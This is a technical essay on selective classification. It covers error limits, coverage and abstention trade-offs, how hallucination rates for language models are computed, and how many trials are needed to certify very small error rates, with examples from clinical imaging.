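Randomising removes the slack, which is the amount by which a learned region's error may exceed the limit. If the region may miss 6% of a class whose limit is 5%, the system uses it with probability 5/6 and otherwise uses the region that contains every input, which misses none. The average error is then at most 5/6 × 6% = 5%. If the slack stays the same, a smaller limit means that the system uses the learned region less often. With a limit of 0.1% and a slack of one percentage point, it would use the learned region only one time in eleven.

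Kalan and colleagues tested neural networks trained with smooth approximations of the problem, limiting the error in each class to 5%. On simulated data from a gamma-ray telescope, their better version abstained on 43% of cases, compared with 60% for Lei's method, and its class errors averaged 4.2% and 4.9%. On spinal measurements from 310 patients, abstention fell from 35% with Lei's method to 26%, but the class errors averaged 4.7% and 5.4% and varied by nearly four percentage points between runs. A single network trained on so few patients could therefore have errors well above the limits.

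Class-conditional limits can still allow a high error rate among inputs given a particular label. Suppose the classifier labels nine of the ten sick patients sick, but also gives that label to 1% of the 9,990 healthy ones. The class-conditional errors are at most 10% and 1%, yet about 92% of the patients labeled sick are healthy. Preventing this requires a limit on the error among patients labeled sick.

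### Groups that the confidence score misjudges

Abstention can also help most patients and harm a minority. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues describe this effect in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021) and on the Stanford AI Lab blog. One of their tasks is to detect pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, so a model can learn to look for the drain instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no drain yet, and these patients most need a diagnosis.

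Average accuracy among accepted inputs rose reliably as coverage fell on all five data sets tested. For the worst-served group, accuracy fell on a set of celebrity portraits labelled by hair colour. On three other sets, including the X-rays, that group's accuracy sometimes fell and never rose by more than ten percentage points until coverage was so low that the measurements became noisy.

Jones and colleagues base their explanation on the margin, which is the model's confidence if the label is right and minus that confidence if it is wrong. Rejecting uncertain inputs removes the margins near zero and leaves the confident labels, both right and wrong. For many common distributions of the margin, including the normal distribution, a group's accuracy among accepted inputs rises if its accuracy is at least 50% when every input is accepted, and falls otherwise.

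For example, suppose the margins in two groups follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and the model gets 90% of the larger group right and 40% of the smaller one. If the system rejects every input with a margin between −1 and 1, these are the results:

| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 62% | 33% |
| Conditional error before rejection | 10% | 60% |
| Conditional error after rejection | 1.8% | 68% |
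| Raw error after rejection | 1.1% | 23% |

In the smaller group, raw error falls from 60% to 23% while the accepted labels become less reliable, so reporting raw error separately for each group would still hide the drop in reliability.

Jones and colleagues found that the most promising remedy was to train the underlying model to do about equally well on each group before adding abstention. Their training method minimises the loss in the group where the model does worst. When groups started with the same accuracy, abstention improved their accuracy at about the same rate. The method needs a group label for every training example, and the designer has to know in advance which groups matter.

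Another approach is to give each group its own threshold. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested this on school science questions with a conditional error limit of 10%. They set a single threshold using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then raised the share of hard questions from a third to a half. The overall conditional error exceeded the limit in 47% of trials with Qwen3-4B and 32% with Llama-3.1-8B. With a separate threshold for each level of difficulty, it stayed within the limit in every trial for both models.

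Salem and colleagues also wanted one guarantee to cover all the groups at once. They certify each group at a stricter confidence level, and a question that fails its own group's test may still pass a broader group's. With the mix of questions unchanged, this lowered Qwen3-4B's coverage from 85% to 48% and its conditional error from 7.0% to 1.8%. Much of the lost coverage was given up for accuracy far beyond what the limit required.

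The groups in this experiment don't represent groups of people well. Salem and colleagues sorted questions by difficulty using the model's own confidence score, which favours thresholds on that score. When they sorted by another model's score instead, a single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials. But in the X-ray task the confidence score itself is misleading, and a separate threshold can't make the model detect fluid when there is no drain.

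### Which questions count in a language-model test?

Tests of factual knowledge in language models calculate error rates with different denominators, often under the same name, "hallucination rate". OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a test that grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on this test. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of questions correctly, answered 26% incorrectly and declined 52%, while the older o4-mini answered 24% correctly, answered 75% incorrectly and declined 1%. The table calculates each error rate from these figures.

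| Measure | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 48% | 99% |
| Wrong, out of all questions (raw error) | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong, out of questions answered (conditional error) | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

OpenAI uses raw error as the hallucination rate. By that measure, the newer model hallucinates about a third as often as the older model. But when the newer model gives an answer, there is a 54% chance that it is wrong, compared with 76% for the older model.

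Much of the fall in raw error comes from answering less. If o4-mini had withheld answers at random until it answered 48% of questions, its raw error would have dropped from 75% to 36% with no better judgement. Only the remaining drop of ten percentage points, to gpt-5-thinking-mini's 26%, needs another explanation. But random withholding would also have halved o4-mini's right answers to about 12%, whereas gpt-5-thinking-mini gave 22%. Raw error alone doesn't show that the newer model gave about a third as many wrong answers as o4-mini and nearly as many right ones.

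Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, uses the denominator in the last row to calculate the hallucination rate on its AA-Omniscience test. This rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and abstentions. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at their highest effort settings. The company describes the rate as a measure of how readily a model guesses when it does not know the answer. The rate resembles a class-conditional error, where the class is the questions the model fails to answer correctly.

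Calculating raw or conditional error from this rate also requires the model's accuracy. If a model with a rate of 59% answered 60% of all questions correctly, its raw error would be 24% and its conditional error 28%. If it answered only 30% correctly, its raw error would be 41% and its conditional error 58%.

The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 20 wrong and declines 30, for a rate of 40%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it had declined, it gets 70 right and 20 wrong and declines 10, and the rate rises to 67%. Raw error stays at 20%, while conditional error falls from 29% to 22%.

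A model that declines almost every question has a very low hallucination rate. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a small model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%. The hallucination rate is therefore meaningful only alongside accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) counts both in the latest version of its overall index, giving accuracy a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%.

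Combining the outcomes into one score sets a penalty for abstaining. Zhang and colleagues point out that an abstention counts as a wrong answer in accuracy over all questions, and as a right one in a hallucination rate over all questions. Artificial Analysis also publishes a score that adds 1 for a right answer, subtracts 1 for a wrong one and gives 0 for abstaining, which puts abstention halfway between the two. In Chow's model this is a penalty of t = 0.5, so a model scores best by answering whenever it is more likely right than wrong. That threshold would be far too lenient for the clinic, where t is 0.05.

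### Reporting coverage or setting a floor

Publishing coverage alongside raw error answers most of the objections about accepted inputs. Readers can then divide raw error by coverage to get conditional error, and they can recognize random withholding because it lowers coverage without reducing conditional error.

Raw error can hide an improvement when coverage also changes. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate component to judge whether a language model's answer is right, and compared it with a threshold on the model's own confidence. On trivia questions, the component had higher coverage than the threshold (30.9% against 20.2%) and lower conditional error (14.5% against 23.0%). Multiplying coverage by conditional error gives nearly the same raw error for both, 4.5% and 4.6%, even though the component released about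 half as many answers again and they were more reliable. On a second set of questions, the component still did worse than never answering, under a score that penalised mistakes heavily.

A designer who needs a guarantee can add a minimum coverage, or floor, c₀. If coverage is at least c₀ and raw error is at most α × c₀, then

conditional error = raw error / c ≤ α × c₀ / c₀ = α.

The floor prevents a classifier from meeting the raw limit by rejecting nearly every input. But when coverage is above the floor, the raw limit is stricter than a direct limit on conditional error. The table shows how much stricter in the uniform example with α = 5%, where a direct limit gives 20% coverage.

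| Floor c₀ | Raw limit α × c₀ | Coverage under the raw limit | Conditional error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| 20% | 1% | 20% | 5% |
| 30% | 1.5% | 24.5%, below the floor | 6.1% |

In the first row, setting the floor too low gives up half the available coverage. With a floor of 30%, no rule can meet both requirements, because 20% is the highest coverage at which conditional error stays within 5%. The designer therefore needs a reasonable estimate of the achievable coverage before setting the raw limit.

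A minimum overall acceptance rate doesn't limit the error among accepted inputs from a rare class or small group. Suppose a group makes up 2% of the clinic's patients and the classifier accepts at least 20% of their scans. Those accepted scans may be as few as 0.4% of all scans. To guarantee an error of at most 5% among them, the clinic would have to limit overall mistakes to 0.02% of all scans. If it instead measures the group's mistakes as a share of the group's own scans, a limit of 1% is enough, but checking that limit requires labelled scans from the group.

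## How much coverage is left at a very small error target?

A designer who sets both an error target and a minimum coverage needs to know whether any rule can meet them. When the error target is very small, whether one can depends on how many inputs have almost no local error.

A selective classifier can bring its conditional error below the Bayes risk by rejecting the inputs with the highest local error. In *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal*, Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava (2024) prove that the lowest achievable conditional error changes continuously and never rises as the abstention rate grows. Every target between the Bayes risk and some lower limit therefore has a smallest abstention rate that meets it. The lower limit is zero if a nonzero share of the inputs has a local error below any positive threshold, however small.

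A classifier may reach a very small error target by using only one of its labels. If the clinic sees many obviously benign scans but no obviously malignant ones, a classifier with a conditional error of 0.01% will never label a scan malignant. To use both labels at that target, it needs near-certain inputs in both classes.

### How fast coverage shrinks

Suppose that for small t the share of inputs with a local error of at most t is

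P(r(X) ≤ t) ≈ A × t^k,

where A and k are positive constants. A larger k means that near-certain inputs are scarcer. Under the best rule, this share is also the coverage at threshold t. Inputs with a local error between u and u + du make up a share A k u^(k−1) du of all inputs, so

raw error = ∫₀ᵗ u × A k u^(k−1) du = A × k/(k+1) × t^(k+1),

and dividing by coverage gives

conditional error = k/(k+1) × t.

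Setting each error equal to its target and solving for coverage gives

- under a raw target, c = A^(1/(k+1)) × ((k+1)ε/k)^(k/(k+1));
- under a conditional target, c = A × ((k+1)α/k)^k.

Coverage therefore shrinks like ε^(k/(k+1)) when the target limits overall error, and like α^k when it limits error among accepted inputs. In the uniform example, A = 2 and k = 1, which gives the earlier results of 2√ε and 4α. The table shows how much of its coverage a classifier keeps when the target is ten times stricter.

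| k | Coverage kept, raw target | Coverage kept, conditional target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | 32% |
| 1 | 32% | 10% |
| 2 | 22% | 1% |
| 3 | 18% | 0.1% |

High values of k arise easily. If the local error is zero at a single point and grows in proportion to the distance from that point, k equals d, the number of features that describe an input, because the volume within a distance t of the point grows like t^d.

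Making a raw target ten times stricter leaves at least a tenth of the coverage, whatever the distribution, because the designer can reject nine tenths of the accepted inputs at random. A conditional target guarantees no such minimum. But under a raw target, the classifier's conditional error falls only like ε^(1/(k+1)). With k = 3, a raw target ten times stricter lowers the conditional error by a factor of 1.8, so most of the labels the classifier still gives are barely more reliable than before.

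Measured coverage can appear to fall more slowly than in any row of the table. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Gangrade and colleagues, one-sided prediction kept 92% of its coverage when the raw target fell from 2% to 1%, and 87% when it fell from 1% to 0.5%. The uniform example keeps 71% each time the target halves. But the CIFAR-10 curve was still getting steeper at 0.5%, so it gives little basis for predicting coverage at 0.01%.

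### Two overlapping classes

Ndaoud and colleagues work out the trade-off for two equally common classes that differ in one measurement. In each class the measurement follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the two centres lie at a distance Δ on either side of a midpoint. The best rule accepts inputs far enough from the midpoint. Their formulas give these coverages:

| Δ | Bayes risk | Raw target 1% | Raw target 0.1% | Conditional target 1% | Conditional target 0.1% |
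|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 38% | 14% | 19% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 96% | 82% | 96% | 80% |

When Δ = 2, rejecting 4% of the inputs more than halves the error and meets the target of 1% error among accepted inputs. Meeting the same target when Δ = 1 requires rejecting 81% of the inputs.

Ndaoud and colleagues prove that the change between these two situations is sharp when the target is very small. Without abstention, a classifier needs Δ to be about √(2 ln(1/α)) to reach an error of α. Let b be the actual Δ divided by this value. If b is between 1/2 and 1, the share of inputs to reject shrinks to zero as α goes to zero, roughly like α^((2b−1)²). If b is below 1/2, the coverage shrinks to zero instead, roughly like α^((b−1/(4b))²).

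The value 1/2 arises because an input at the centre of its own class has a local error of about e^(−2Δ²), which equals α when b = 1/2. When b is larger, a typical input is safer than the target requires, and the classifier has to reject only the unusual inputs near the midpoint. When b is smaller, a typical input is too risky, so the classifier can accept only unusually clear ones.

In the theorem, the classes can move apart as the target shrinks. In a real problem the distance between them is fixed, so b falls as the designer tightens the target, and coverage eventually collapses. With Δ = 2, b reaches 1/2 at a conditional target of about 0.03%. At a target of 0.001%, coverage is about 30%. With Δ = 1, b is below 1/2 at any target under 14%.

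### Zero error when labels have no noise

Some problems have a definite right answer for every input. The best classifier's local error is then zero everywhere, and the only obstacle to zero error is that the learner does not know which classifier is best.

For this case, El-Yaniv and Wiener assume that the labels exactly follow some function in a family the learner knows in advance, and that the n training examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as future inputs. Their learner keeps every function in the family that labels all the training examples correctly, and accepts a new input only if all these functions give it the same label. The true function is always among them, so an accepted label is certain to be correct, even if the training sample is unlucky. An unlucky sample can only reduce coverage.

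No learner with the same guarantee can accept more. If a learner accepted an input on which two of the remaining functions disagreed, its label would be wrong under one of them, and either could be the true function. The best rule therefore doesn't apply a threshold to a confidence score.

For a family of N functions, with probability at least 1 − δ,

c ≥ 1 − (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

With 100 functions, 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, coverage is at least 99.3%. The possible loss of coverage grows in proportion to the number of functions, N, whereas in ordinary learning, where the classifier must answer everything, the corresponding term grows only like ln N. With a million functions, the formula guarantees no coverage until the learner has about 700,000 examples. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a family of functions for which the dependence on N is this bad, apart from constant factors.

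For infinite families of classifiers, there may be no coverage. In one example, the classifiers are straight lines that separate two classes, and each class lies on one of two arcs that bulge towards each other. However many examples the learner has, all the lines that fit them agree on a positive label only inside a polygon whose corners lie on one arc. The polygon touches the arc only at isolated points, so a new input falls inside it with probability zero. The same is true of the other class, so the learner rejects everything even though a perfect classifier exists.

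The arcs are a worst case. If the inputs come from a finite mixture of normal distributions, El-Yaniv and Wiener's guaranteed coverage approaches 100% as n grows. The bound contains ln n raised to a power of about d²/2, where d is the number of features, so it is informative only when d is small. The rule is easy to run for linear classifiers. The system adds the new input to the training set, first with one label and then with the other, and rejects the input if a linear classifier can fit both versions.

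All of this requires noise-free labels. A single mislabelled training example can rule out the true function, and the remaining functions may then agree on a wrong answer.

### When no input is safe

At the opposite extreme, every input has a local error of at least, say, 0.5%. A conditional target of 0.1% then forces the classifier to reject everything. A raw target of 0.1% allows coverage of up to 0.1/0.5 = 20%, which the classifier can reach if at least a fifth of the inputs have a local error of exactly 0.5%.

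If each of the clinic's 10,000 scans had a local error of exactly 0.5%, the clinic could accept 2,000 at random and expect ten mistakes, so the expected error rate among accepted scans would still be 0.5%.

This favours a raw target for a clinic that can tolerate ten automatic mistakes and wants to automate as much as it can within that limit. A conditional target would give full coverage at α = 0.5% and none at 0.49%. But the 8,000 rejections don't make an automatic label any more likely to be correct for a patient who receives one. The specialist reads 200 scans for each automatic mistake avoided. If the uncertainty lies in the images themselves, the specialist needs further information, such as a biopsy, to do better than the classifier.

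Only a fixed limit on the number of mistakes can justify accepting a random 20% of scans. Without such a limit, the clinic should reject every scan if a rejection is less than 0.5% as bad as a mistake, and accept every scan if it is more than 0.5% as bad. Accepting a random fifth is never better than the better of these two policies.

### The least a given classifier must reject

The results so far assume the best possible labels. Often the designer has a finished classifier with a known error μ at full coverage and can only choose which of its labels to withhold. Two calculations then give the minimum abstention.

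Each rejected input removes at most one mistake. To bring raw error from μ down to ε, the classifier must therefore reject at least a share

μ − ε

of all inputs. For a conditional target, the accepted inputs contribute at most α × c to μ, and the rejected inputs contribute at most 1 − c, which happens when every one of them would have been wrong. So μ ≤ αc + (1 − c), which means that the abstention rate is at least

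(μ − α) / (1 − α).

Both limits assume that the classifier rejects nothing but mistakes. With μ = 10% and a target of 1%, they are 9% and 9.1%. Making the target ten times stricter raises them only to 9.9% and 9.91%, because once nearly all the mistakes are gone there is little left to remove. The limits therefore give almost no idea of what a very small target costs in practice, as the uniform example shows (μ = 25%):

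| Target | Least possible abstention | Abstention under the best rule based on r(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw, 1% | 24% | 80% |
| Raw, 0.1% | 24.9% | 93.7% |
| Conditional, 1% | 24.2% | 96% |
| Conditional, 0.1% | 24.9% | 99.6% |

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, June 2026) proposes the second limit as a test to run before attempting a guarantee. If μ is above α, every choice of threshold, score and calibration method requires at least this much abstention. Kotte also gives a version for losses that never exceed some value M below 1, in which M replaces the 1 in the denominator. The minimum is then higher because rejecting an output removes a loss of at most M.

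Kotte applied the test to six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on eight sets of tasks. At a conditional target of 10%, the minimum abstention, averaged over five of the models, was 0% for extracting data into a fixed format, 28.4% for finding names in news text (CoNLL) and 78.2% for answering NQ Open questions, where the models' average error was 80.4%. The name-finding tasks use a loss that gives partial credit. A better model lowers the minimum directly. On CoNLL, the minimum was 35.6% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 15.6% for the largest. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so stronger ones should start from a lower μ.

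The test can rule out a target but can't show that it is achievable. Kotte tried to certify 716 combinations of model, task, score and target, with targets of 20% or less, and the most successful of three statistical methods certified 80. Kotte splits the abstention beyond the minimum into two parts. One is due to the order in which the score ranks the outputs. The other exists only for losses with partial credit, where there may be too few complete failures to reject. When every label is either right or wrong, the whole excess comes from the ranking.

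### Confident mistakes and poor ranking

Rabanser and Papernot try to separate the effect of ambiguous inputs from that of a poor score. They compare the real system with an oracle that accepts every correctly classified input before any misclassified one. The selective classification gap at coverage c is the oracle's accuracy on its accepted inputs minus the real system's accuracy on its own. If the classifier's accuracy at full coverage is a, the oracle's accuracy is 100% up to a coverage of a, and a/c beyond it. Very small targets usually require a coverage below a, where the gap equals the real system's error rate among accepted inputs.

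They prove that the measured gap is at most the sum of five terms:

- noise, the average error that even the best label would have on the accepted inputs;
- approximation error, which arises when the model is too simple to find the best label;
- ranking error, the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs;
- statistical error from a finite test set;
- a remainder for imperfect training and for changes in the data.

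The sum is only an upper limit on the gap, because the terms overlap. In the uniform example, when x is the score, the gap at 20% coverage is ten percentage points, but the noise term alone is ten points and the ranking term adds five. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the terms interact, which makes it hard to attribute the gap to a single cause.

Rabanser and Papernot change one factor at a time in their experiments and measure the gap averaged over all levels of coverage. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images, the gap was 8.6 percentage points for a simple network and 3.3 for ResNet-18, a larger one. For the simple network, temperature scaling reduced the gap only to 8.5 points, while an ensemble of five networks reduced it to 6.5.

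Rabanser and Papernot found a similar pattern in a language model, Gemma 3, on the exam questions of MMLU. The average gap was 10.7 points for the 4-billion-parameter version and 8.2 for the 12-billion-parameter version. For the smaller version, it was 1.8 points on the easiest quarter of the questions and 31.6 on the noisiest quarter. They attribute this difference to noise in the questions. But they sorted the questions by how far people and language models agreed on them, so the noisiest quarter probably also contains questions that have a clear answer but are hard for models.

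At very small targets, the most damaging failures are mistakes with the highest confidence, because no threshold removes them without also removing the best labels. Suppose a fault in the uniform example reverses 0.5% of the labels at random without changing the scores. An input with a local error of r then has an error of 0.99r + 0.5%, so even the most confident labels are wrong 0.5% of the time. Coverage drops from 4% to 2% at a conditional target of 1%, and from 2% to zero at a conditional target of 0.5%. At a raw target of 1%, it drops only from 20% to 19.1%. A rare fault can therefore make a small conditional target unreachable while barely changing the average error, and a designer using a raw target may not notice it.

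The scores in Kotte's tests were often close to useless for ranking. Guessing would rank a good output above a bad one 50% of the time. The margin between the model's two most probable next tokens did so 49% to 62% of the time on every task except data extraction, where it reached 82%. Asking the model the same question ten times and checking how often the answers agreed did better, at 60% to 82% across all the tasks. Combining several scores raised the figure by 0.4 percentage points on average, and never allowed a case to be certified that no single score could certify.

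Errors in the estimated probabilities also matter more when coverage is low. Ndaoud and colleagues bound how much conditional error a classifier adds by using estimated rather than true class probabilities. The main term of their bound is divided by coverage, so the same estimation errors can count a hundred times as much at 1% coverage as at full coverage. This penalty disappears if the estimates are accurate enough among the accepted inputs. A classifier tuned to a fixed error may sometimes keep abstaining more than necessary even as its training set grows, particularly when many inputs have local errors close to the threshold.

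They also tested their method on predicting which of 6,172 criminal defendants in the United States would reoffend, as 2,990 did. The targets were an error of at most 5% among the accepted members of each class. Averaged over 100 random splits of the data, the classifier abstained on about 98% of the defendants, yet its errors on new cases were 9.6% and 12.1%, about twice the targets or more. The calibration set had about 1,543 defendants, so a coverage of 2% left around 31 for checking the thresholds. If these were evenly divided between the classes, a rule could meet the 5% limit only by making no mistakes on the 15 or so defendants in each class, which could happen by luck.

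## What evidence does a very small error target require?

The reoffending study had perhaps 15 accepted defendants in each class for checking its classifier's thresholds. A classifier that is wrong 18% of the time has a 5% chance of getting 15 cases in a row right, so even a perfect record on that many defendants could not have shown that the error was no more than 5%. The same calculation gives the test size needed for any error target.

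### No mistakes in n trials

Suppose that each trial goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of no mistakes in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is at most 0.01%, a tester needs about 3 / 0.0001 = 30,000 trials without a mistake. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no mistakes in that many trials would be less than 5%.

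If one mistake occurs, the tester has to include the chance of exactly one:

(1 − p)^n + n p (1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 4.74/n.

The same target then takes about 47,000 trials. Each further mistake raises the number again.

| Mistakes observed | 95% upper limit | Trials needed for 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 105,000 |
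| 10 | 17.0/n | 170,000 |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. Somebody who plans 30,000 trials, sees one mistake and extends the test to 47,400 has two chances to pass, so a classifier with an error of exactly 0.01% would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

The test in the first row is also hard for a good classifier to pass. A classifier with a true error of 0.005%, half the target, makes 1.5 mistakes on average in 30,000 trials and has only a 22% chance of making none. To give it about an 80% chance of passing, the tester needs about 194,000 trials and must allow up to 12 mistakes. So 30,000 trials is the minimum, and is realistic only for a classifier whose true error is far below the target.

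### How many inputs and how many labels

For raw error, every input is a trial. A rejected input cannot receive a wrong automatic label, so it counts as a success without anyone checking it. At 20% coverage, the clinic can test the classifier on 30,000 scans and need reference labels for only the 6,000 that the classifier accepts.

Only accepted inputs count as trials in a test of conditional error. The clinic needs 30,000 accepted scans, all with reference labels, so at 20% coverage it must process 150,000 scans. At 10,000 scans a month, this takes 15 months, compared with three months for the raw test.

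| Coverage | Inputs, raw target | Labels, raw target | Inputs, conditional target | Labels, conditional target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 20% | 30,000 | 6,000 | 150,000 | 30,000 |
| 1% | 30,000 | 300 | 3,000,000 | 30,000 |

The raw test needs fewer labels only because it establishes a weaker claim. At 1% coverage, its 300 correct labels in a row show only that the conditional error is at most 1%.

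Only members of the class count as trials for a class-conditional limit. Testing thirty sick patients without missing a case bounds the error rate among sick patients at about 10%. If 0.1% of patients have the disease, the clinic has to examine about 30,000 patients to find thirty who are sick.

### Why general learning bounds are too loose

Gangrade and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a region learned from n examples exceeds its error limit by no more than

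√( C × (d ln n + ln(C/δ)) / n ),

where d is the VC dimension of the family of regions, δ is the tolerated chance of failure and C is a constant that depends on the number of classes. Even if everything above the n were equal to 1, the slack at n = 5,000 would be 1/√5,000, or 1.4 percentage points. That is nearly three times a target of 0.5%. Cutting the slack to a tenth of that target would take 4 million examples, and cutting it to a tenth of a 0.01% target would take ten billion.

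With realistic values, the bound is looser still. For the 45,000 training images of CIFAR-10, it exceeds 100% once d is above about 4,200, even with C = 1. A network such as ResNet-32 has roughly half a million weights, and the VC dimension of such networks is generally at least of that order. The result is still useful because it shows that one-sided prediction is learnable exactly when the VC dimension is finite.

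The bound is loose partly because it has to hold for every region in the family at once, but a bound can also be loose for a single classifier fixed in advance. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of outcomes between 0 and 1, adds √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) to the observed error rate, or 1.7 percentage points at n = 5,000 and δ = 5%. If those 5,000 trials contain no mistakes, Hoeffding's inequality limits the error to 1.7%, while the zero-failure calculation limits it to 0.06%.

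A measured error rate varies less by chance when the true rate is small. Its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true error rate and n is the sample size. At n = 5,000, this is 0.7 percentage points for an error rate of 50% and 0.1 points for one of 0.5%. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case at every error rate, whereas bounds based on the binomial distribution or on the variation in the sample become narrower as the error falls.

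For small p, the standard deviation of the estimate as a fraction of p is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of mistakes. The relative precision of the estimate therefore depends only on that number. With n = 5,000 and a target of 0.5%, the threshold is based on about 25 mistakes, with a standard deviation of about 5. If the count is 25, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate is 0.32% to 0.74%.

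Gangrade and colleagues chose their CIFAR-10 thresholds on 5,000 validation images, so this range applies to them. For Cats & Dogs they had 2,000 images, which gives about ten mistakes and a range of 0.24% to 0.92%. Sampling error in the validation and test sets together should scatter the test errors around the 0.5% target with a standard deviation of about 0.12 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.19 points on Cats & Dogs. Yet the reported errors of all four methods are within 0.04 points of the target on both data sets. It is unclear why they are so close, and a designer who sets a new threshold on samples of this size should expect larger deviations from the target.

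### Many candidates and one data set

Choosing among many settings on the same validation images makes the chosen setting look better than it is. Gangrade and colleagues chose among 3,000 combinations of network and cut-off. Under a raw limit, searching one network's cut-offs carries little risk, for the reason given earlier, but choosing among the 30 networks is riskier.

Suppose that 30 networks are equally good, and that at some coverage each has a true raw error of 0.5%. On 5,000 images each makes about 25 mistakes, give or take 5, and if the counts are independent, the luckiest network makes about 15. If the target allows 25 mistakes, the designer loosens that network's cut-off until its count reaches 25, to get the highest coverage. This also raises its expected count by about ten, to 35, so its true error rises to about 0.7%. In practice this selection bias is smaller, because networks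 tested on the same images make many of the same mistakes.

The simplest remedy is a second labelled sample that the designer uses only once, after fixing the network and the threshold. The figure of 30,000 then needs no correction. If the designer instead uses one sample and divides the 5% chance of failure among m candidates, as in the multiple-threshold guarantees described earlier, the test requires ln(m/0.05)/ε error-free trials. For a target of 0.01%, that is 60,000 trials with 20 candidates and 110,000 with 3,000.

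A team that fails a test, adjusts the classifier and tries again on fresh data introduces the same bias, but more slowly. If ten successive versions all have an error of exactly 0.01%, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes.

### Wrong reference labels

A tester counts a mistake when the classifier's label differs from the reference label, and some reference labels are wrong. Let η be the share of trials with a wrong reference label. The tester's count can be wrong only on those trials, so

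|measured error − true error| ≤ η.

If a fraction η of the reference labels is wrong, a perfect classifier would have a measured error of η. If a classifier matches the labels in all n trials of a test, the tester can conclude only that its true error is at most about 3/n + η. With η = 0.2%, no sample is large enough to show that the true error is at most 0.01%, unless the tester also knows how the classifier's mistakes overlap with those in the reference labels.

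The direction of the bias depends on that overlap. With two classes,

measured error = true error + η − 2 × P(classifier and reference both wrong).

If a fraction η of the reference labels are wrong, and these errors are unrelated to the classifier's, they raise the measured error by almost η. But a classifier trained on labels with the same errors may repeat them, and the test then counts those mistakes as correct.

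Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to find suspicious labels in ten well-known test sets and asked people to check them. They estimated that 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. CIFAR-10 was among the cleanest, with 54 confirmed errors in 10,000 test images. But a target of 0.5% error, measured against the given labels, allows only 50 mistakes, so a perfect classifier that answered every image would miss the target.

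Medical reference labels often come from radiologists' reports, which contain mistakes too. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (2024), software compared 25,104 chest X-rays with their reports and flagged 5,289 discrepancies. A radiologist from outside the two hospitals reviewed these in less than five hours and found 47 X-rays (0.19% of the total) with a clinically relevant finding that the report had missed. *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists* (2023), a similar study at one British hospital trust, found rates of missed findings from 0.02% for rib fractures to 0.92% for emphysema.

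Reviewing only the disagreements takes little work, and it corrects cases where the test counted a correct label as a mistake. But it misses any X-ray on which the software and the report make the same mistake, so both studies give minimum error figures. To rule out a shared-mistake rate above 0.01%, experts would have to carefully relabel a random sample of about 30,000 agreements and find no mistakes.

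### Scans that software clears alone

Some medical systems are allowed to label scans only as "normal" without a human, and they pass every other scan to radiologists. An automatic mistake is a cleared scan that shows disease. A false alarm lowers coverage but is not an automatic mistake, because a radiologist still reads the scan.

Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, applied a commercial system to breast scans from Norway's screening programme taken between 2004 and 2021. Two radiologists had originally read each scan. Hovda and colleagues fixed the share of scans that the software would clear and counted the cancers among them. The table adds the raw errors calculated from their counts.

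| Coverage | Screen-detected cancers cleared | All known cancers cleared | Raw error, screen-detected | Raw error, all known | Share of all known cancers cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 | 363 | 0.002% | 0.036% | 4.7% |
| 70% | 107 | 732 | 0.011% | 0.072% | 9.4% |
| 80% | 200 | 1,038 | 0.020% | 0.102% | 13.3% |
| 90% | 423 | 1,539 | 0.042% | 0.151% | 19.8% |

Screen-detected cancers are those that the radiologists found at the screening. The larger count adds interval cancers, which mostly came to light within two years of a negative result. At 70% coverage, including them raises the number of mistakes from 107 to 732. Neither count is exactly right, since some interval cancers were probably not yet visible. The radiologists had also missed the interval cancers, so letting the software clear 70% of the scans would have added 107 missed cancers to theirs.

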